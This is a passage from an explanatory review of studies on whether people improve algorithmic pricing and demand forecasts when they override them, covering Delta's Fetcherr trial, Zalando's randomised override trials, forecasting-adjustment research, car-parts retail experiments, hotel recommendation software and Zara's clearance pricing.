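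The simulation covered only routes with at most two flights a day and no competing nonstop flights, so the results might differ on routes with more competition. It also changed the forecasts and the algorithm along with the organisation, so the boundaries between departments can't account for the whole difference. Still, it suggests that last-minute passengers have benefited from the airline's clumsy arrangements.

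### Delta and Fetcherr

Delta Air Lines wants to combine the two departments' work. *Delta Will Use AI To Cut Costs*, a travel blog post (Leff, 2026), describes the plan that Glen Hauenstein, then Delta's president, presented to investors in November 2024. Software would produce one price for a particular search at a particular moment, instead of choosing from a list of fares. Delta is working towards this with Fetcherr, an Israeli company that sells AI pricing software.

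Hauenstein called the plan "a full reengineering of how we price" and compared the software to "a super analyst" working around the clock, according to Fortune (2025). He told investors that early results for unit revenue, which is revenue relative to the seats an airline flies, were "amazingly favorable". This assessment comes from the company running the trial and includes no figure.

In Delta's trial, Fetcherr's software managed 1% of the airline's domestic schedule in November 2024, AJC (2025) reports. On a July 10, 2025 earnings call, Hauenstein said the share was about 3% of domestic flights and that he expected it to reach 20% by the end of the year, according to AirlineGeeks' *Senators Press Delta For Details On AI-Guided Ticket Pricing*. The 20% was a plan and doesn't show what share Delta achieved. In a November 2025 letter published by the Office of Rep. Chuy García (2025), members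 of Congress wrote that Delta intended to eventually use the software for all its pricing.

When three senators asked about the software, Delta (2025) described it more modestly, as a "decision-support tool" that it was still evaluating in test markets. The software combines purchasing data, forecasts demand for particular routes and flights, and recommends fares above and below the current ones. Analysts "oversee and fine-tune" the recommendations to fit the company's strategy. Delta also denied using personal data to set fares for individual customers. That alleged practice is now the subject of a proposed class action filed on December 1, 2026, according to TechSpot's *Delta Air Lines sued over claims it uses AI and personal data* (2026).

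Delta did not tell the senators what happens to a recommendation if no analyst responds to it. Hauenstein's remarks to investors suggest that the new fare goes on sale anyway, which would be machine-led execution. The reply to the senators suggests recommendation mode. Delta had reason to emphasise the software's independence to investors and the analysts' control to politicians.

Analysts are unlikely to approve every fare individually in the long run because there are so many. Delta says it has tens of millions of fares on sale at any time and publishes changes several times a day. Reviewing 20 million fares once, at one second each, would take an analyst about 5,600 hours, or nearly three working years. Most fares don't change every day, and analysts could perhaps approve each recommendation while the software handles a small share of flights. To extend the software to the whole network,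 Delta would probably have to let analysts approve fares in batches, as Zalando does, or show them only the exceptions.

In August 2026, Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, said on a podcast that AI could help raise the company's profit margin from 10% to 15%, which would increase profit by 50%. As Leff quotes him, Bastian was talking mainly about cutting costs by "two, three, four points" over several years through better decisions on matters such as crews, fuel and engines, which would bring the margin to between 12% and 14%. Better revenue decisions were another source of improvement, so the 15% figure is not an estimate of what AI pricing would earn. WSB-TV's *Delta CEO says AI could mean higher profits* (2026) also reported on his expectations.

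Bastian prefers the term "augmented intelligence" because he expects AI to make Delta's employees "smarter and better". Leff expects the airline to automate many of their decisions, but this is his own interpretation. In the remarks Leff quotes, Bastian neither gave a newer figure for the share of fares the software handles nor described what analysts now do.

The effect on passengers may depend on the flight. Constantin, drawing on Bloomberg reporting, expects AI pricing at airlines such as Delta and Virgin Atlantic to remove bargains on busy routes and cut fares on quiet ones. In a simulation by Hortaçsu and colleagues, some passengers also gained while others lost, but the difference depended on when they booked.

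### Posting a price or recommending one

Some prices must be set too quickly for a person to approve each one. *Learning Choice Model Trees for Feature-Based Multi-Product Pricing* (2026) describes a 23-week randomised trial across 48 markets, in which a large low-cost airline in the Asia-Pacific region tested software that sets fees for choosing a seat. The airline divides its seats into nine groups, from premium rows to the cheapest standard ones. Each time a passenger requests the fees, the software sets all nine together, because a higher fee for the front rows may lead the passenger to choose a cheaper row or skip paid seat selection.

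An analyst cannot check nine fees in the time a passenger's web page takes to load. People can influence the fees beforehand, by choosing the software's goal, data and limits, or audit them afterwards. The software bases the fees on features of the customer as well as the trip, so it may come close to personalised pricing, depending on which customer features it uses.

The airline trained the software on data from an earlier experiment in which it had varied the fees at random. Companies tend to charge more when demand is high, so a model trained on ordinary sales records might wrongly predict that high prices don't put customers off. Setting prices at random prevents this error, but someone has to approve prices that the company expects to be wrong for some customers.

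According to Huelden and colleagues, Garcia and colleagues (2023) studied the opposite arrangement in hotels, where software recommends room prices and managers decide whether to use them. One theme of the study is that human decisions can be slow and costly.

| Case | What happens if nobody acts | Where people have influence | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zalando | The algorithm's discount takes effect | Revenue target, guardrails, deeper discounts | Detailed study, mostly by company staff |
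| Large US airline | The algorithm releases seats at the listed fares | List of fares, demand forecasts | Outside economists with internal data and code |
| Delta | Not clear from its public statements | Analysts adjust recommendations | Company statements and press reports |
| Asia-Pacific airline | The software's seat fees take effect | Goal, data and limits set in advance | Randomised trial at an unnamed airline |
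| Hotels | The old price stays | Managers accept or reject each recommendation | Observational study |

The best-documented companies chose to give researchers access and may not be typical. Zalando could decide what its employees published. The American airline stayed anonymous and had the right to remove confidential information from the study. Companies with badly controlled pricing software have little reason to agree to such a study, so the public record probably makes human oversight of pricing look more orderly than it usually is.

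## Do people improve the forecasts they change?

Demand forecasting offers the best evidence on whether people's changes help, because a company can compare both the software's forecast and the planner's version with actual sales. Forecast value added, the measure that Baker recommended and Vermorel rejected, is the software's error minus the planner's. Suppose the software predicts that a shop will sell 100 coats, a planner raises the forecast to 120, and the shop sells 105. The change raised the error from 5 to 15, so the forecast value added is −10.

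The planner was right that the forecast was too low, but raised it too much. The forecast needed an increase of 5, and any increase of less than 10 would have made it more accurate. In general, a change in the right direction helps if it is less than twice the correction needed. Cautious changes in the right direction are therefore fairly safe, but any change in the wrong direction makes the forecast worse.

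Researchers average this measure over hundreds or thousands of forecasts. They also need both versions of each forecast, from before and after the change, which Microsoft's comparison of its experts with its revenue model did not provide.

### Four companies and 60,000 forecasts

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) was the first large study of such changes. It covered more than 60,000 forecasts from a pharmaceutical company, a food company, a maker of cleaning products and a retailer. At each company, software forecast the sales of every product, and staff from departments such as sales, marketing and production met to review the figures. On average, the staff's changes made the forecasts more accurate at the three manufacturers but not at the retailer.

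*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier working paper on the same four companies, reports that the manufacturers' planners changed between 61% and 92% of their monthly forecasts. The table shows how the errors changed, as percentages of actual sales.

| Change at the manufacturers | Number | Mean error before | Mean error after | Median error before | Median error after | Wrong direction |
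|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upward | 4,013 | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% | 34% |
| Downward | 3,392 | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% | 28% |

Downward changes reduced both the median and the mean error. Upward changes reduced the median error slightly but raised the mean by more than ten percentage points, because a few of them made the forecast far worse. Part of this gap between downward and upward changes arises because percentage errors can be much larger when a forecast is too high than when it is too low. If a shop sells 50 coats, a forecast of 200 is wrong by 300%, but a forecast of zero is wrong by only 100%. Downward changes were also less often in the wrong direction, a measure that avoids this problem, but the difference was much smaller.

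Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, put the manufacturers' average gain from all these changes at 3.6 percentage points. They add that banning upward changes would have raised the gain to more than 20 points. That figure seems to count only the forecasts that planners lowered. The 3.6 points are an average over all the forecasts they changed, and on that basis the gain with a ban would be about nine points, still more than twice as large.

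When the retailer's planners raised a forecast, the average error doubled from 32% to 65%. Fildes and Goodwin found that the planners were often choosing how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, rather than predicting sales, and calling the result a forecast. It was therefore unfair to judge the planners by these errors, but calling a stock target a forecast was itself a problem, because a colleague could easily mistake it for expected sales.

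### Optimism and noise

About a third of the manufacturers' upward changes went in the right direction but not far enough, and these reduced the error by an average of 16 percentage points. Another third went too far and raised the error by 8 points, and the remaining third went in the wrong direction and raised it by 44. Fildes and colleagues attribute this pattern mainly to optimism. Planners expected too much from promotions and price cuts, perhaps because sales and marketing staff were enthusiastic about them.

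Optimism does less damage when a planner lowers a forecast than when they raise one. If the forecast is 100 and sales will fall to 70, an optimistic planner might lower the forecast only to 85, which still halves the error. If a promotion will instead raise sales to 110, the same optimism might lead the planner to raise the forecast from 100 to 130, which doubles the error. Downward changes could therefore look better even if planners were equally optimistic about good and bad news.

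Planners also reacted to noise, the random ups and downs in sales. In the meetings that Fildes and Goodwin observed, people could explain almost any movement in a sales graph. When sales rose before a price increase, they said customers were stocking up. When shown that sales had not risen before an earlier increase, they said high interest rates had put customers off. Some companies fitted their software to only the last six months of sales, which gave it little chance of telling a trend from noise. A consultant also told the researchers that, regardless of the products involved, people tended to change more of the forecasts discussed early in a meeting and approve the later ones with little scrutiny.

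The pattern extends beyond these companies. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025) reanalysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Changes typically improved accuracy and bias for only just over half of products. That is a weak result, because small random changes would help nearly half the time. But the figure doesn't reflect the size of the gains, so a few large corrections could still make the work worthwhile. Upward changes were again more likely to do harm, while downward changes, especially large ones, usually helped.

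The reanalysis found only weak evidence that planners made good use of relevant information the software lacked. They seemed to respond to irrelevant or less useful cues instead, which is a serious problem for the argument for discretion. Fildes and Goodwin (2024), in *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts*, give a large error in the previous forecast as one possible cue. If a shop forecasts sales of 100 coats for a week and sells 130 by pure chance, the best forecast for the next week may still be 100, but a planner embarrassed by the error will be tempted to raise it.

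Poor software gives planners more to correct. The four companies used simple statistical methods, and at the retailer, simply repeating the previous week's sales gave a more accurate forecast than either the software or the planners did. Results from that period could therefore overstate how much planners would add to a good modern system. McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, studied about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was switching to AI forecasts, and ran two laboratory experiments. People sensibly made smaller changes as the forecasts improved. But they reacted more strongly to errors they believed an AI system had made than to those of a traditional system that performed identically. Planners could therefore overreact to the mistakes that remain after their company introduces a better AI system.

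### Correcting the planners' bias

If planners make the same kind of mistake repeatedly, a company can correct for it without banning their changes. Fildes and colleagues' working paper describes a simple formula:

corrected forecast = a × software's forecast + b × planner's change.

The researchers estimated a and b from past results, separately for increases and cuts. For the three manufacturers together, a was close to 1 in both cases. But b was 0.45 for increases and 0.99 for cuts, so the formula kept less than half of what planners added and almost all of what they cut. In the coat example, the formula would turn the planner's 120 into about 108, reducing the error from 15 to 3.

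They then tested this correction on forecasts they had not used to estimate it. They also tested a forecast halfway between the software's and the planner's, following Blattberg and Hoch's rule of thumb.

| Mean error | Software | Planner | Halfway | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, increases | 32.3% | 42.5% | 38.1% | 32.9% |
| Manufacturers, cuts | 52.6% | 29.8% | 49.3% | 28.6% |
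| Retailer, increases | 30.3% | 47.7% | 38.5% | 27.4% |
| Retailer, cuts | 35.2% | 23.6% | 27.8% | 18.9% |

The correction was more accurate than the planners in every row. For the manufacturers' increases, it was no better on average than ignoring the planners, though its median error was lower. Taking the halfway point improved on the planners' increases but lost much of the benefit of their cuts. In a separate test, cancelling the smallest half of all changes did not reliably improve accuracy, though it would save the planners a good deal of time.

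In the 2025 reanalysis, Fildes and colleagues also found that a procedure to remove bias from planners' forecasts made the forecasts more accurate. But planners may react to being corrected. A planner who wants 20 extra coats, and learns that the company keeps only 45% of each increase, can ask for 44. Others may stop taking care over a number that somebody else will change. The tests could not detect either reaction because they used old forecasts from planners who didn't know about the correction.

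### When a worse forecast earns more

The more accurate of two forecasts can cost a company more, even though companies care about accuracy because they expect it to save them money. Suppose a shop loses $40 whenever a customer wants a coat it doesn't have, and $5 for every coat left over. Demand turns out to be 104 coats.

| Stock | Error | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 4 lost sales | $160 |
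| 112 | 8 | 8 coats left over | $40 |

A planner who raised the forecast from 100 to 112 doubled the error but saved $120. Her forecast value added is −4, which would count against her in a monthly review.

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains the usual rule for setting stock, which is to divide the cost of being one unit short by the sum of that cost and the cost of having one left over. The result is the share of the time that stock should cover demand, here 40/45, or 89%. If demand follows a bell curve centred on 100, with a standard deviation of 10, the shop should stock about 112. It would then lose about $85 on average, compared with about $180 if it stocked 100. *Humans-in-the-loop forecasting* (Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, 2019) similarly advises planning for unusually high demand when shortages cost much more than surpluses.

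This does not mean that planners should inflate forecasts. The software may already add extra stock. If it turns a forecast of 100 into a stock of 112, a planner who raises the forecast to 112 will make it order 124. If demand is 104, the shop has 20 coats left over and loses $100 instead of $40. The planners at the British retailer risked this double counting because nobody had clearly separated the forecast from the stock decision.

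Lokad criticises forecast value added for lacking a sound financial perspective. The example supports that criticism if a company uses the measure to judge stock decisions, but not if the company wants to find out whether planners can predict sales. A company has to measure profit to learn whether the planners' changes make money.

### Two experiments with car parts

Two field experiments in car-parts retailing measured profit and reached opposite overall results. The earlier one is Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*. The retailer had a tool that flagged poorly performing products for removal from particular stores, to free shelf space. Its merchants, the head-office buyers who decide what the stores stock, vetoed more than half of these removals. According to George Mason University, the company then followed the vetoes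 in some stores and ignored them in others, chosen at random. The trial covered more than 30,000 products and lasted 12 months.

This design is strong because it compares profits between stores that followed the merchants' vetoes and stores that overrode the same vetoes. For example, if a merchant wanted to keep a slow-selling water pump, some stores kept it and others removed it. Following the merchants' vetoes raised profitability by more than 23% on growth-stage products, which were new to the market, but reduced it by 5.77% overall, because most products were mature or in decline.

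*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports the later experiment, in which merchants at an American car-parts chain could change the demand forecasts that the company's algorithm used to set stock levels. The study compared products whose forecasts the merchants could change with products left entirely to the software. The two groups had similar margins, past stock and supplier size. The merchants' changes raised profitability by 4.92% on average.

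| | 2020 experiment | 2025 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| What merchants could change | The decision to remove a product from a store | The demand forecast |
| What happened next | The store kept the product | The algorithm recalculated stock |
| Comparison | Stores that followed the vetoes and stores that ignored them | Products with and without merchants' changes |
| Sample | More than 30,000 products | 17,476 products, 96 suppliers, 24 merchants |
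| Effect of merchants' changes on profitability | −5.77% | +4.92% |
| Where changes helped most | Growth-stage products | High-margin products, products with little history, products from large suppliers |

Almost all the gains in the 2025 experiment came from the products that had earned the most total margin in the previous year. When Kesavan and colleagues ranked products by that margin, the top tenth accounted for about two-thirds of the benefit from merchants' changes, and the top fifth for 97%. In three of the lower tenths, the changes reduced profit. They calculated that letting merchants change only the top 30% would have produced a 7% larger gain than letting them change everything, because it would have avoided those losses.

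The researchers chose that 30% after seeing the results, so another company should expect a smaller improvement. But the rule is easy to apply because a company already knows last year's margins. It also makes sense to spend people's time where a better forecast is worth the most. The average gain of 4.92% is a poor reason to have merchants review all 17,476 products.

Gains in profit did not always match gains in accuracy. Merchants' changes cut the average squared error by 61% for growth-stage products. They left the error almost unchanged for established products as a whole, yet profit still rose on those with high margins. Profit also rose more on products from large suppliers than on those from small ones, although accuracy improved about equally for both. A company that judged these merchants only by forecast value added would have missed part of their contribution.

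### Changing the forecast or changing the decision

Managers may do better when they change an algorithm's inputs than when they replace its decisions, which could explain the opposite results. A merchant may learn from a manufacturer that a new brake pad is selling well at car dealers. If she raises the forecast, the algorithm can still combine her information with its data on costs and stock. If she instead has to approve or reject the removal of a part from individual stores, she needs to know which stores serve drivers who own the right cars, and the tool's data on local car registrations are probably better than her guess. After the 2020 experiment, George Mason University suggested a similar division of work, in which buyers choose the products and the algorithm allocates them to stores.

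The experiments don't prove this explanation, because they differed in other ways too. In 2020, merchants could only veto a removal, so every override kept a product on the shelf. Optimism could easily influence those decisions, as it can when people raise a forecast. In 2025, merchants could move a forecast in either direction, and their increases and cuts nearly cancelled out on average. The 2020 tool also showed merchants products that were already performing badly. The software may also have differed in quality, and weaker forecasts would have left merchants more to improve.

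To measure how much it matters where merchants intervene, a company would have to assign similar products at random to two groups, let the same merchants change forecasts in one and final decisions in the other, and compare profits. Despite the differences between the two experiments, merchants helped with new products in both, which fits the earlier point about suppliers' knowledge.

Some evidence also suggests that changing a formula's inputs is not always better than overriding its output. Baek and colleagues tested language models on 1,320 stock-ordering problems. In one arrangement, the model estimated demand and other inputs for a standard ordering formula. In another, the formula recommended an order and the model could override it. With Google's Gemini 3 Flash, letting the model override the order produced a profit score of 0.538, compared with 0.501 when the model supplied the inputs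 and 0.445 for the formula alone.

They then had 69 participants play an ordering game in a classroom experiment. Participants who could override the formula's order scored 0.466, against 0.376 for the formula alone. Those who could override an order from the formula and the language model together scored 0.534, against 0.482 without a person. When participants could only give the model general guidance every four periods, they scored 0.464, no better than the model without their guidance. People helped partly because they noticed missing deliveries when the model did not.

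People can improve results by replacing a machine's decision, at least when they have time to examine each one. Participants in the game managed one product at a time and saw the results of their orders. A merchant responsible for thousands of parts has much less time for each, and may do better by correcting only a few important forecasts.

### What the software doesn't know

Even a manager with real private information can make forecasts worse, because her changes also contain mistakes. Kesavan and colleagues show how good the information has to be. Let ε be the software's error (its forecast minus actual demand) and η the manager's change. The variance of the new error is

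var(ε) + var(η) + 2cov(ε, η).

The second term is the variation her changes add. The third is negative if she tends to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. Her changes reduce the variance only if cov(ε, η) is below −½var(η). In the 2025 experiment, the second term added 2,361 to the variance and the third removed 4,130, a net reduction of 1,768. If the merchants had made equally large changes with less than 57% as much useful information, the forecasts would have become less reliable by this measure.

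Many people do not separate what only they know from information the software has already used. Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, found that people tend to take a fixed average of their own forecast and the algorithm's. If the software forecasts 100 coats and a manager guesses 130, she settles on 115 whether her guess reflects a magazine feature missing from the software's data or only last month's sales, which the software has already included. She changes the forecast too little in the first case and too much in the second. In an online experiment with 20 products, this habit raised prediction errors by 20% to 61%.

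In a second experiment, telling people which data the algorithm used reduced their errors by 25%. In a third, the researchers steered people away from averaging and towards using only their private information to change the forecast, which reduced errors by 34%. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* supports asking a manager how much the algorithm's forecast should change because of information the algorithm lacks, instead of asking how many coats the shop will sell. A manager with no such information can answer "zero". The paper proves, for simple models, that this question leads to better predictions when people's answers contain random errors.

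This comes close to what Vermorel and Baker each want from salespeople, since it collects their knowledge without asking them to redo the whole forecast. The company can also correct the answers before using them. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes a method by Flicker (2025) that removes the bias from managers' demand forecasts and then chooses how much to stock. Across eight experiments, the method did better than the managers' own orders and the algorithms it was compared with.

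Better questions won't help much if managers have a reason to give a wrong answer. FM Magazine reports a study of a car-parts retailer whose managers overrode 48% of stocking recommendations in one product category. They probably shouldn't have done so in 38% of all cases, or about four in five overrides. The retailer supplied independent shops as well as its own, and some independent owners saw the software as a ploy to sell them more parts. Managers' overrides reduced stock 37% of the time for independent shops and 7% of the time for the company's own. Many of the parts they removed for independent owners would probably have sold, so downward changes did harm here, although they usually help in ordinary forecasting. The researchers suggest selling to these owners on consignment, so that they don't pay for a part until a customer buys it.

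## Do managers improve the prices they override?

Price overrides are harder to judge than changes to a sales forecast, which a company can compare with later sales. A retailer that cuts a coat from €80 to €60 finds out how many people buy it at €60, but not how many would have bought it that week at €80. One solution is to block some overrides at random and compare profits. Zalando has done this twice. Its system posts the algorithm's discount unless a category manager proposes a deeper one.

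### Blocking the least promising overrides

The first trial lasted 15 days and covered only overrides that looked likely to do badly. Zalando's software predicted the profit margin at the manager's price and at the algorithm's price, and Huelden and colleagues ranked the overrides by the difference. They took the bottom half, because blocking those overrides carried the least risk for the business. The sample included 32,897 products in the 12 countries that pricing managers had picked for the trial.

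The researchers had to decide what to randomise. Randomising customers would have meant showing two people different prices for the same coat, which most online retailers consider unethical. Randomising single products would have distorted the results. If one black coat stays at €80 while a similar one drops to €60, some customers will switch to the cheaper coat, and the override will appear to have created sales that it only moved from one coat to the other.

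Huelden and colleagues therefore grouped products that customers might treat as substitutes, separately in each country, which produced 5,593 clusters. They sorted these into sets of 32 with similar past revenue and blocked the overrides in 16 clusters from each set. The category managers didn't know about the trial and went on proposing discounts as usual. The researchers then compared the clusters with and without blocked overrides by how much their results had changed since the two weeks before the trial.

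Blocking the overrides raised prices by 30%, reduced the number of items sold by 65% and revenue by 60%, and increased profit by 237%. The 30% is a change in the logarithm of price, so the ordinary percentage increase was closer to 36%.

The overrides probably did poorly partly because category managers propose the same discount for every country. When the researchers blocked the overrides, discounts on the same product varied more between countries. But the trial didn't test this explanation separately, so it is unclear how much of the lost profit came from uniform discounts and how much from discounts that were too deep everywhere.

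### What a 237% gain means

A percentage gain can be very large because the starting figure is small. If the products brought in €1 million of revenue and €10,000 of profit with the overrides, a 237% gain in profit would add €23,700, or about 2.4% of the original revenue.

Zalando may even have been losing money on these products with the overrides. Huelden and colleagues divided the change in profit by the size of the profit or loss with overrides, so the resulting figure doesn't show which it was. When they split the products into two halves by predicted quality, one half made money with the overrides and the other lost money, but they don't say which. If the half with the worse predictions lost money, as seems likely, their figures imply that the products as a whole did too. In that case, for every €100 the products lost with the overrides, they earned about €137 without them.

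The percentages are also misleading about which half gained more. Blocking the overrides raised profit by 144% in the worse half and by 477% in the better half, but the gain in euros was 58% smaller in the better half. The percentage was higher there because the better half started with so little profit or loss.

The short trial creates a different problem, because coats that Zalando doesn't sell during the trial are still in the warehouse afterwards. Suppose a coat costs €40. At the manager's price of €45, the company sells 60 coats in two weeks and earns €300. At the algorithm's price of €60, it sells 21 and earns €420. The algorithm's price earns €120 more but leaves 39 more coats unsold. If the company later has to clear them at €30, it loses €390 on them, and its total profit falls to €30, well below the €300 from the manager's price. If it can sell them at €50, it earns another €390,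 and the algorithm's advantage grows to €510.

Zalando aims to maximise profit over the year, according to *Setting optimal prices during a sales event steered by humans* (Gouttes, 2024), a presentation on the company's pricing. A two-week trial is too short to establish which prices do that. Category managers often override a price because they fear having too much stock at the end of the season, so the trial may have included the cost of their discounts but only part of the benefit.

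### Blocking every override

The second trial lasted 13 days and covered about 650,000 products in eight countries. This time, Huelden and colleagues blocked all overrides, including those that looked promising, in randomly chosen clusters. Managers had overridden the price in about 7% of product-country combinations.

On those items, blocking the overrides raised prices by 14% and reduced revenue by 38%. Profit fell by 13%, but this could be chance, since the plausible range for the true effect is from a 29% fall to a 4% rise. The result is weak evidence that the overrides were helping, and it is not evidence that they made no difference.

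The 13% fall in profit is a fairer estimate than the 30% given by a simpler comparison of only the two weeks of the trial. Items in the blocked group happened to be earning about 22% less than the others before the trial began, and the 13% figure takes this into account.

The average conceals a large difference between overrides with good and bad predictions. The table shows what happened when the researchers blocked each half.

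| Overrides blocked | Price | Items sold | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted quality below the median | +14% | −27% | −21% | +10% (could be chance) |
| Predicted quality above the median | +14% | −50% | −51% | −32% |

Managers cut prices by about the same amount in both halves, but the overrides roughly doubled the number of items sold in the top half and raised it by just over a third in the bottom half.

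If a coat costs the company €40, cutting its price from €60 to €52 reduces the profit on each sale from €20 to €12. The company then has to sell two-thirds more coats to earn the same profit. The discount raises total profit if sales double, but lowers it if they rise by only a third. A category manager who knows that a particular coat will sell much faster at €52 can therefore help a good deal, but the same cut on a coat that few people want at any price reduces profit.

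Overrides can also affect the prices of products that managers never touched. Blocking overrides raised the prices of the affected items, but the average price across the whole blocked group fell by 0.3%. Huelden and colleagues think the algorithm was lowering other prices to keep the overall level steady. If they are right, a deep discount on coats may lead the software to discount boots less, and looking only at coats would miss part of the override's effect. Across the whole range, revenue and profit were each about 4% lower when all overrides were blocked, but chance could explain both differences.

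Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando, and the fourth had been a research fellow there since 2022, according to *Dr. Tobias Werner*, a university profile from DICE. Outsiders would have struggled to run these trials, but the company's interests couldn't have influenced what they published. The results offer some reassurance, because a company that only wanted to advertise its algorithm could have published the first trial and left out the second.

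### Hotels where prices rarely change

*Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2023) covers nine hotels that received recommended prices from a software company for every room type and arrival date. Unlike at Zalando, the old price stayed in place if a manager did nothing. The hotels were family-run and had about 50 rooms each, so pricing took up only a small part of the manager's week.

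The recommended price for a given room and date changed about once every seven days, while the manager changed the actual price about once every 35 days. When managers changed a price, they copied the recommendation exactly in about 85% of cases, rising to 95% when the recommendation had moved by more than 10%. Garcia and colleagues attribute the higher rate to managers responding to large changes even on busy days, when accepting a recommendation with one click is much easier than working out a price.

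Because changing prices takes effort, the software company also has a reason to exaggerate the changes it recommends. It advertises the extra revenue its customers earn, so it wants managers to update their prices often. In Garcia and colleagues' model, the loss from a wrong price grows with the square of the error, so a price 10% too low loses four times as much as one 5% too low. A larger recommended change therefore gives a busy manager a stronger reason to act.

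Suppose the software company's data support raising a room's price by 10%, but the company recommends 12%. Managers in the model know the company exaggerates, so they read 12% as 10%. The company still can't switch to honest advice on its own, because managers would read 10% as about 8% and be more likely to leave the price unchanged. When a manager is too busy to make the correction and just accepts the recommendation, the hotel charges the exaggerated price.

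Garcia and colleagues estimate that the recommendations exaggerated price changes by about 20% on average, and by between 5% and 50% at individual hotels. They inferred this from managers' behaviour, without seeing the software's code. Their main evidence is that when managers typed in their own prices, their changes were only about 72% as large as recommended. Part of that gap arises because managers type in a price mainly when they disagree with the software, and the model allows for this.

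In the same model, the managers' decisions reduced the expected loss from wrong prices by only 1% to 2% compared with never changing prices. Letting the software set every price would reduce it by 4% to 36%, depending on the hotel. About 80% of the improvement over the managers would come from changing prices more often, and the rest would come equally from removing the exaggeration and saving the effort of processing information.

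No hotel tried full automation, so these figures depend on the model being right about what managers know and how burdensome they find effort. In the model, at least 64% of the loss would remain even with full automation, because managers could find out things the software couldn't, such as that the hotel's chef is on leave. Garcia and colleagues estimate that managers could have very precise information but rarely take the time to use it.

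Since most of the gain comes from speed, a hotel might get much of it by letting the software post its price each day unless the manager objects. She could then spend the time saved on the few dates she knows something about. Garcia and colleagues note that some pricing companies already offer a version of this, in which the software makes changes within an agreed range and needs approval for any outside it.

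The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes a study by Bianchi and Brière (2024) in which investors received automated advice to rebalance their portfolios and could ignore it. Leaving the final decision to the investors cost them very little. Waiting for a person may be less expensive here than in hotel pricing because a portfolio can drift from its target for a few weeks and still be close to the right one, whereas a hotel loses a night's revenue when a price that is too high leaves a room empty.

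### Software that imitates the salesperson

Companies that sell to other companies often let salespeople set a separate price for each order. In *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer worked with an American metals seller that cuts aluminium and steel to order. Its salespeople talk to customers every day and may realise from a phone call that an order is urgent and the customer will pay more.

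Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer built a separate model of each salesperson, using her past quotes to estimate how her prices depended on things such as the cost of the metal, the size of the order and the identity of the customer. The model calculated what she would normally charge, not the most profitable price. The metals seller provided a test of whether the consistency that Bucklin and colleagues valued in such models was worth money.

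For eight working days, the company randomly assigned more than 2,000 incoming quotes to two groups. In one, the salesperson saw her own model's price and could accept it, move towards it or keep her original price. In the other, she saw no recommendation. Profit per line (each product requested in a quote) was $10.95, or 11%, higher with the recommendations.

The model had less information than the salesperson, so the improvement presumably came from making her more consistent. She might otherwise have charged too much in the afternoon to make up for a bad morning, or given too much weight to something a customer had just said. This is a strong result for recommendation mode, although eight days is a short time and the novelty of the recommendations may have made people more careful. It provides little evidence about overrides, because the company didn't require any salespeople to use the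 model's price.

Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer estimated how likely customers were to accept different prices, then simulated what would happen without the salespeople. Using the model for every quote raised expected profit by 4.9% compared with the salespeople's prices. A mixed system, in which a second program decided whether the model or the salesperson should price each quote, raised it by 7.8%. That program gave salespeople the more complex orders, such as those with many items or special processing.

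The two simulations are comparable with each other, and they suggest that leaving the right orders to people would add nearly 3% to the profit from full automation. The simulated gains aren't comparable with the 11% gain from the trial, so the study doesn't show that recommendations work better than automation.

### Watching the wrong number

Managers with good information can still make poor changes because they are pursuing the wrong goal. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) studied this at the fashion chain Zara. In a 2008 pilot, software that recommended clearance prices increased revenue by almost 6%. But when Zara introduced the software more widely in 2010, the managers who set each country's prices often ignored its recommendations.

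Data from seven clearance campaigns suggest that managers were still using their old method of looking at how quickly the stock would run out. In countries where Zara owned the stores, each extra week needed to sell the remaining stock made managers 2.3% more likely to reject the recommendation and their changes 10.8% larger.

In the example of the 400 winter coats, £80 cleared the stock fastest, but £100 brought in £7,200 more revenue by spring. A manager who judges the price by how quickly the stock sells will prefer £80, even though it brings in less money.

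Each additional price to set made managers of Zara's own stores 6.8% more likely to depart from the recommendations. Managers of franchised stores tended, if anything, to accept more recommendations as their workload grew. Zara's own managers seem to have handled a heavy workload by returning to their old habits, and franchise managers by leaving more to the software. A company therefore can't assume that giving people more prices to review will lead them to override less.

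Zara twice changed the information on managers' screens. It first added the revenue measure that the software was designed to maximise, which had no significant effect. It then added a reference point so that managers could tell whether a figure was good or bad. After both changes, the share of recommendations that franchise managers accepted rose by 9.5 percentage points, from 46.4%. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca report that revenue also rose. Zara didn't introduce the changes at random, so other developments could have contributed to these increases. However, the changes cost little and left managers free to disagree with the software.

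*PepsiCo Deploys AI-Driven Pricing and Promotion Optimization at Scale* (2026), the company's own account, describes a tool that immediately shows planners how overriding a price would affect volume, revenue and margin, including sales of competing products. Planners use it to account for things the model omits, such as relationships with retailers. PepsiCo says this has been central to building trust in the system, but doesn't say whether the planners' changes increase profit.

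### How overrides change what the algorithm learns

All these comparisons treat the algorithm as fixed, but many pricing algorithms keep learning from sales. An override changes the price and therefore the sales data the algorithm learns from next. Chen, Cohen, Miao and Wang examine this effect in a theoretical paper, which Cohen's consultancy, CRA, summarises in *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026).

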